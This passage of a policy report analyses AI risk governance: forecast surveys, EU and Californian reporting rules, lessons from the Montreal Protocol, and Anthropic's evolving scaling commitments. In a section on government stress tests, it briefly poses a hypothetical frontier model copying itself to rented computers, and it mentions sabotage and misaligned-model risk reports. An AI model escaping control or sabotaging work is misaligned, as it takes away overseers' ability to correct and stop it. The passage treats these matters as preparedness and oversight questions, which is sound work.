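The first term is the average variance within the scenarios, and the second is the variance between their means. Suppose two equally likely scenarios have mean growth of 1% and 2%, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Both means are half a point from the overall average of 1.5%, so the variance between scenarios is 0.5², or 0.25. The variance within them is 2², or 4. The choice of scenario therefore explains 0.25 of the total variance of 4.25, or about 6%.

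The economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 were similar. Karger and colleagues further divided each term into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
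| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for only 16.4% of the total, and nearly all of it concerns what happens to growth once AI reaches a given level. This contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics. In their written explanations, economists who expected modest growth cited slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

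The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the survey in its preliminary report and correctly notes that the vast majority of expert disagreement lies within scenarios. But most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about growth rather than disagreement among them. The panel also describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. In the survey, 1.2% is the economists' median forecast for all productivity growth, up from 0.97% in 2025, so AI's share would be much smaller.

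The survey's final sample includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted. Each scenario also combined progress in software with progress in robotics, so two people who imagined the same scenario may have pictured different machines. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most participants who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

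More importantly, the result depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI will add only about one percentage point to growth. If the two scenarios in the example had means of 1% and 10%, the difference between them would explain 84% of the variance. Someone who expects advanced AI to cause explosive growth therefore has good reason to care most about which path AI takes.

Variance also understates the importance of an unlikely scenario. The economists gave rapid progress a probability of only 14%, but they were most uncertain about growth in that scenario. The standard deviation of growth in 2030 was 1.98 points in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.36 in the other two combined. By 2050, their median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work was 55% in the rapid scenario, down from about 62% now, and their combined forecasts gave roughly a one-in-seven chance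 that it would fall below 45%.

A scenario report on AI should give a range of outcomes for each path and show how much of the range comes from different assumptions about adoption, employment and safeguards. A single outcome for each path would repeat the weakness of the NGFS scenarios, where a single damage function hid most of the uncertainty. Estimates of catastrophe also need a range for each path, because the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly about what would happen after very capable AI arrived.

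### Reporting duties for AI developers

European and Californian rules now require large AI developers to report on risk, but neither set prescribes common scenarios.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must write scenarios for every "systemic risk" they identify, and must always cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must then estimate how probable and severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words. They must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

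The code therefore goes further than IFRS S2, which does not require probabilities. But the full reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. An estimate in words also has the same ambiguity as the AI panels' "plausible".

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They choose their own scenarios and methods, but can be fined up to $1 million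 for a violation.

Letting developers choose their own methods has some value while researchers disagree about how to model the risks, since a compulsory method could spread one mistake to every company, as the NGFS damage function did. But outsiders cannot compare two developers that assess different attacks under different assumptions. Regulators could avoid both problems by prescribing the scenario and leaving the method open. They might ask every developer to suppose that its models improve twice as fast as planned for a year, and to report whether its monitoring, security and staff could keep up. To give the exercise the force of the 2009 bank test, regulators would also have to decide beforehand what a developer must do if they could not keep up.

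Governments can test themselves in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented computers. Even if officials disagree about how likely this is, they can ask who would detect it today, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need to shut the computers down. In the team's trial ratings, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities examined, so one missing capability could make the response fail.

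## Treaties designed to be tightened

A stress test can estimate the harm a bad future would do, but to make that future less likely, governments have to agree on limits, often before they know how strict the limits should be. A treaty can start with modest duties and include a procedure for tightening them. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, works this way, and its first version required far less than later evidence showed was necessary.

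### Falling estimates and an unexpected hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, rise to that height, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences then made several estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose.

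| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the first two figures and mentions a British government report that expressed doubt about whether such estimates meant much. The last two appear in a chronology, NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A NASA assessment from this period helps explain why the totals were unstable. Models predicted a loss of about half the ozone 40 km up but small gains lower down, where ozone is most concentrated. The total was the difference between these two effects, so a small revision to either could change it a lot.

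The estimates also depended on assumptions about future emissions. The 1979 figure assumed that companies would keep releasing CFCs at the 1977 rate, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed that CFC use would grow until 2050, and projected an ozone loss of 50% or more by 2100. Much of the gap between that projection and the Academy's last estimate probably came from assumptions about industry rather than chemistry.

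None of the models predicted the ozone loss over Antarctica. In May 1985 a British team led by Joe Farman reported that spring ozone there had fallen to about 40% below its 1960s level. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that computers processing satellite data had rejected such low readings as errors. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled from its natural level without visible effect before it crossed a threshold nobody had known about and the ozone collapsed.

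Two months before Farman's paper, governments signed a convention in Vienna that provided only for research and the exchange of information. When talks on limits resumed in December 1986, some scientists blamed the Antarctic ozone hole on CFCs and others on natural movements of air. Benedick writes that most regarded it as an anomaly and that the case for controls still rested on unproven theories. The United States first proposed a 95% cut in CFCs, then lowered the figure to 50% under pressure from some of its own officials.

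On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. They agreed to freeze CFC use at its 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They also agreed to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. On the same day, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and measured low ozone wherever chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction suspected of destroying ozone, was high. Physics Today's *Ozone depletion at the poles* reported that by May 1988 the data left no doubt that CFCs were mainly responsible.

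EPA's 1988 analysis suggests why governments could act without knowing the size of the loss. It estimated that an agreement like the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion by 2075, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if EPA had overestimated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. The result was more sensitive to the weight EPA gave the distant future. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 6% cut the benefits from avoided cancer deaths to about 12 times the cost.

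### Tightening without a new treaty

Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) quotes David Fahey, a co-chair of the treaty's science panel, who compares the 1987 agreement to building a brake pedal. The car would still crash, but "at a slightly slower speed". The treaty also gave governments a way to press harder. Most of the procedure is in Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*:

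1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost at least every four years.
2. Governments propose adjustments based on these assessments, and the treaty's secretariat circulates the proposals at least six months before a meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority can decide.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notification. No parliament has to ratify it.

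The original rule also required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Governments replaced that condition in 1990. Under the London Amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the two-thirds must now include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, so either group can block a change but no single country can. Governments have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, but a country that could lose a vote has a reason to compromise. By contrast, in the IPCC, which works only by consensus, a few governments have held up a timetable for six meetings.

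The 1987 text also made the 50% cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

Adjustments can change limits only on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The table lists the main changes. Its dates are for industrialised countries, except where it mentions developing ones.

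| Meeting | Adjustments | Added by amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons end by 2000 | More CFCs and two industrial solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons end by 1994, CFCs by 1996 | HCFCs, which were early replacements for CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs; methyl bromide ends by 2010 | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide ends by 2005 | Licences for trade in the chemicals |
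| Beijing, 1999 | Smaller allowances for supplying developing countries | Bromochloromethane |
| Montreal, 2007 | Faster HCFC cuts; developing countries end them by 2030 instead of 2040 | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

New evidence prompted the first large revision of the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, although models had predicted no global loss for at least 20 years at existing emission levels. Scientists also calculated that merely stabilising chlorine would make the Antarctic hole permanent, so a 50% cut would not be enough. The London adjustments became binding just over eight months after governments agreed on them, according to the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete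 the Ozone Layer* (1990). Chlorine levels are now falling, and NASA reports the first signs that the hole is recovering.

### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

Benedick calls science the indispensable element in the Montreal Protocol. Science explains the later cuts well but the signing less well, because at the time the Academy's latest estimate of ozone loss was also its lowest and researchers still disagreed about the ozone hole.

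Others credit cheap substitutes, but these were partly a result of the treaty. Manufacturers suggested in 1986 that they could make safe substitutes if the price was high enough. But Benedick points out that the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that the treaty made research profitable by guaranteeing that the CFC market would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes, and AT&T announced a solvent derived from citrus fruit.

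Because few companies made CFCs, governments could monitor production easily. But a few large companies can also lobby effectively, and Benedick's team once came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. American producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986. Producers stood to gain from some forms of regulation. The EPA estimated that production quotas, by making CFCs scarcer and more expensive, could transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers to producers by 2000.

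The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) argue in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that this made joining worthwhile for each country as long as enough others joined. Developing countries also needed money. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help them pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

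American self-interest largely explains why the treaty began. The EPA calculated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion at a cost of $21 billion even if no other country took part. Trade restrictions and payments better explain why nearly every country eventually joined. The assessments and the adjustment procedure explain how a weak treaty became strict enough to work.

### The Paris Agreement's voluntary ratchet

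Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments submit a new climate pledge every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last. In the global stocktake, they assess how far their combined effort falls short of the agreement's goals. But a majority of governments cannot tighten another country's pledge, and the agreement neither penalises countries that miss their pledges nor restricts trade with those that leave.

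The Paris Agreement's record is mixed. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3–2.5 °C this century if countries fully carried out their pledges, and 2.8 °C under current policies. The projections had been 3–3.5 °C when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would have brought some of that improvement without the agreement. New pledges were due in February 2025, but by the end of September only about a third of the parties had submitted or announced one. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

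A stricter agreement might have had fewer members. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Most countries also lack the incentive to cut carbon dioxide that the United States had to control CFCs, because each country pays for its own cuts while most of the benefit goes to others.

### Experiments with an unknown threshold

Fear of a shared catastrophe might make countries cooperate even without enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea on 400 students in Germany, who played for money in groups of ten. Each player could give the group up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each. Each chip given paid every member €0.05, but if the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.

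Each player started with €31, of which €11 was available for chips. With a threshold of 150 chips, if all ten players gave 15, each would finish with €32.50. If nobody gave anything, each would finish with €16. Players could announce proposals and pledges before they decided, but neither was binding.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips given |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
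| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the damage had no significant effect on cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. Players who did not know the threshold pledged about 16 chips each but gave about half that number.

A short calculation shows why. If the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, plus the usual €0.05, so a selfish player will not pay €1 for it. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. More generally, if the possible thresholds span *R* chips, an expensive chip pays for itself only if

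15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that *R* must be no more than about 15.8.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students. They kept the average threshold at 150 and varied the range.

| Range of thresholds | Value of an extra chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
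| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the first row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Shrinking the range from 100 chips to 20 was not enough to secure cooperation in this game, so better science may do little to help until it has narrowed the range a great deal.

### From students to governments

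Governments negotiate repeatedly and can see what others have done. To reflect this, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025). When the threshold was known to be $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, three of ten groups gave $120 or more, but average contributions fell only from $119 to $101, a much smaller drop than in the single-round game.

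In another version, a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132. Seven of ten groups then gave at least $120, up from three, although with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Only two gave the $132 needed to guarantee safety. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 players. Uncertainty reduced contributions when the average threshold required three-quarters of the players' money, but not when it required half.

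These results make it less certain that countries facing an unknown threshold will fail. Knowing the threshold might also help governments less than it helped the students. The students were in identical positions, so equal shares were an obvious solution, and about half of those who knew the threshold gave exactly 15 chips. Countries differ in wealth, past emissions and exposure to harm, so they could agree on a threshold and still argue for years over who should do what. But governments can write penalties and payments into treaties, which the students could not do. The experiments are best read as evidence about agreements held together only by fear, and Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that climate treaties need enforcement like the Montreal Protocol's.

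### What an AI treaty could borrow

AI shares one of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. An agreement between their two governments could therefore cover most frontier development, at least until training becomes cheap enough for many others.

General-purpose AI lacks a harmless substitute. A refrigerator can run on another coolant, but the abilities that let a general-purpose model repair software also help it break into computers. Narrower models can replace it only for some jobs. The Montreal Protocol created demand for new chemicals, and an AI treaty could do the same for safer methods by setting a date after which developers may not release a model that they cannot reliably monitor. But chemists in 1987 already had promising candidates, while AI researchers do not know whether such monitoring is achievable.

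Nobody knows how capable AI would have to become before people lost control of it, either, and experts don't agree on how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players did not even know the probabilities. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites another study that found no significant effect.

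Cooperation could survive wider uncertainty about the threshold if the potential loss were larger. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have paid for itself even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that expects loss of control to kill its whole population might therefore hold back as long as others did, while one that expects modest damage would not. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about the damage did not undermine cooperation, but every player knew that the average loss was €15. The experiments did not test players who disagreed about that average, as governments do about AI.

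Trade measures could strengthen the incentive to join an AI treaty, because few companies make advanced AI chips and members could refuse to supply countries outside it. But governments already restrict chip exports to rivals. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), from a programme led jointly by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, argues that such controls reflect zero-sum thinking and leave less room for cooperation. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining the treaty. An AI treaty would need to offer the same way out, but American officials might resist this if they want to keep China behind.

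Montreal's procedure would also be slow for AI, because it requires six months' notice before a meeting and another six months before a decision takes effect, a year in total. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a limit on training compute would be six times looser by the time an adjustment took effect. Governments could solve part of this problem by copying the automatic 50% cut, so that the limit fell each year on a fixed schedule unless a two-thirds majority voted to keep it unchanged.

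### Where AI diplomacy stands

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

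The Paris Call resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985, which also committed its signatories to share information and did not limit production. But Vienna was a treaty, and both the United States and the European Community, home to the largest CFC producers, signed it. The Paris Call does not include the United States or China, the two governments whose agreement matters most.

Two weeks later, António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN General Assembly has already created a forum for such talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside its scientific panel. A year is short compared with the two and a half years ozone negotiators needed to get from Vienna to Montreal. A framework agreed by November 2027 would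 probably contain only modest duties, so the rule for changing them would matter more than the duties themselves. Negotiators would do well to settle that rule at the start, because once governments know which limits are coming, those likely to lose a vote will have a reason to oppose majority voting.

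## Thresholds at AI companies that are meant to trigger action

Since 2023, some AI companies have also tried to settle rules for their own models in advance. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a stated action if a model crosses a stated threshold. Someone who expects AI to help amateurs build biological weapons by 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both support a promise to add strong safeguards once a model can do so. The person who expects it in 2060 has little reason to object, because they don't expect anyone to have to pay for the safeguards for decades.

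A promise to act at a threshold is fragile if people agreed to it expecting the burden to be far off. If the company reaches the threshold early, they have to take on that burden immediately and may want to change the terms.

### The five parts of a commitment

The table shows the parts of an if-then commitment, using Anthropic's pre-2026 policy on chemical and biological weapons as an example. It is based on Anthropic (2026) and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

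| Part | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A model could significantly help people with modest resources and expertise to build such weapons |
| Test | Exams in biology, and trials of how much the model helps people in practice |
| Required safeguard | Filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model |
| Decision-maker | Anthropic's own leadership, including a "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
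| Consequence of failure | A pause in development and release until the safeguards are ready |

This is a capability threshold, because it describes what a model can do. A risk threshold would limit the probability of a harm, as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds the more principled basis for decisions but think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use directly. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

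Suppose a company accepts a one-in-10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. If 100 people a year would try, each can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. If only ten would try, the limit is one in 100,000. The choice of capability threshold therefore depends on how many people would try, which is disputed. If a company publishes only the capability threshold, readers have to guess how much risk it has accepted.

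### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. The policy defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely blank, because Anthropic did not yet know what safeguards such models would need. Anthropic hoped that the policy would push its staff to build safeguards in time and that competitors would copy it. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act.

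OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third-level safeguards for some models. It was not sure that they had crossed the threshold, but it did not have to settle that first because it could add filters at a reasonable cost.

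In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses in compliance from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic made a more important change in May 2025, the month its third-level safeguards took effect. It amended a footnote on which attackers they had to withstand. The security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

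### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The American government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the levels it had left blank in a way that was easy to meet, but it thought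 this would go against the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will follow the stricter industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its safety goals are now public targets that it grades itself against, and it must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

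Critics saw the change as a broken promise, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the purpose of tying oneself to a mast is to prevent a later change of mind, and the original promise was valuable to outsiders because it would hold when a pause became expensive.

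Anthropic's argument about competitors is still serious, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. It hoped then that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the difficult thresholds came close, and they were not.

### Risk reports and outside reviews

The risk reports partly replace the lost commitment with disclosure. Anthropic had tried the format in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR an unredacted draft to review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

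In May 2026 METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's first full report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

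*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Crossing a threshold can lead a company to install a safeguard, but someone still has to check that the safeguard keeps working. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that doubting Anthropic's risk reports was a mistake, because the company revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose.

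Such reports give outsiders something to argue with, but a critical review does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a company can redefine a limit as it approaches. Three versions applied in 2026.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Until February | A model that can fully automate entry-level AI research |
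| From February | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| From July | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI |

On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first version of the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold. In April it clarified that the new one referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling productivity (perhaps a four- to ninefold increase in productivity, by Cotra's estimate), so anyone who had read the threshold as referring to productivity would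 have expected Anthropic to cross it much sooner.

The July version also changed the baseline. Anthropic now compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI. Progress across the industry had already roughly doubled in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so doubling the faster pace is a higher bar than doubling the average for 2018–2024. Each change has a reasonable justification. Overall progress matters more than productivity to a government that needs time to respond, and the new baseline avoids counting a speed-up that AI did not cause. But Anthropic, the company the threshold was meant to restrain, made both changes, and both made the threshold harder to cross.

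### How Anthropic crossed it

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it stated that it had crossed the threshold, basing this judgment on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on its current models.

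Five days earlier, METR had called it only "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's wider assessment of Anthropic that the company had already crossed it. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress.

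A threshold gives earlier warning if a company's expectations are enough to cross it. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But outsiders cannot check those expectations. Anthropic stopped METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models, and the prospectus does not state which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

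At this threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic tests of its models' alignment, including examination of their internal workings;
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
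- risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic had already done some of this work, so crossing the threshold required less new action than it otherwise would have. It had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October.

The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Anthropic thinks a developer at this point should make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, and not even thieves backed by a leading state could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. In the prospectus, it wrote only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

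### The pacing steps of November 2026

Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced several measures to slow the company down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed its next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

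*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. It had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard than it had met so far. No incident prompted the decision. In effect, Anthropic briefly did what its original policy would have required, but it did so voluntarily and could reverse the decision.

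As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to observe a similar wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and would let an agency extend it.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development.

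| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research; about 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff and models can keep improving their methods in November and December and use the improved methods in the January run. A waiting period applies to every new model, and each model helps build the next, so the delays add up.

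These figures are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer slowdown, so it has a high standard for what counts as a useful one.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while Lifland estimates how much time it gives everyone else. A company can give up a large part of its lead and still postpone the danger by only a few days.

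A waiting period has an advantage over most thresholds because nobody has to show that a model is dangerous before the rule applies. Officials would still have to decide which models have the "significantly greater capabilities" that trigger the wait, but comparing a new model with an old one is easier than proving that the new one could cause a catastrophe.

### Tests that cannot give an answer

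For most thresholds, a company needs that harder kind of proof. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. The results do not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end.

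Measuring how much AI speeds up research is just as difficult. METR ran randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this method stopped working partly because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, so the trial underestimated the effect. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

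When tests are ambiguous, whether a company acts depends on what has to be proved and by whom. The company must act if the rule requires safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks an ability, but it can delay if the rule requires them only once someone has shown that the model has the ability. Anthropic used the first, stricter rule for its filters in 2025, when the burden of precaution was fairly small. The same rule would be much more burdensome if it required a pause, because a company could lose its lead over a false alarm. A commitment could therefore set a low standard of proof for filters and inspections and a higher one for stopping development.

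### Competitors that carry on

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares Anthropic's safety levels with the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" and runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. All three companies named the people who decide and promised to withhold models that lacked the required safeguards.

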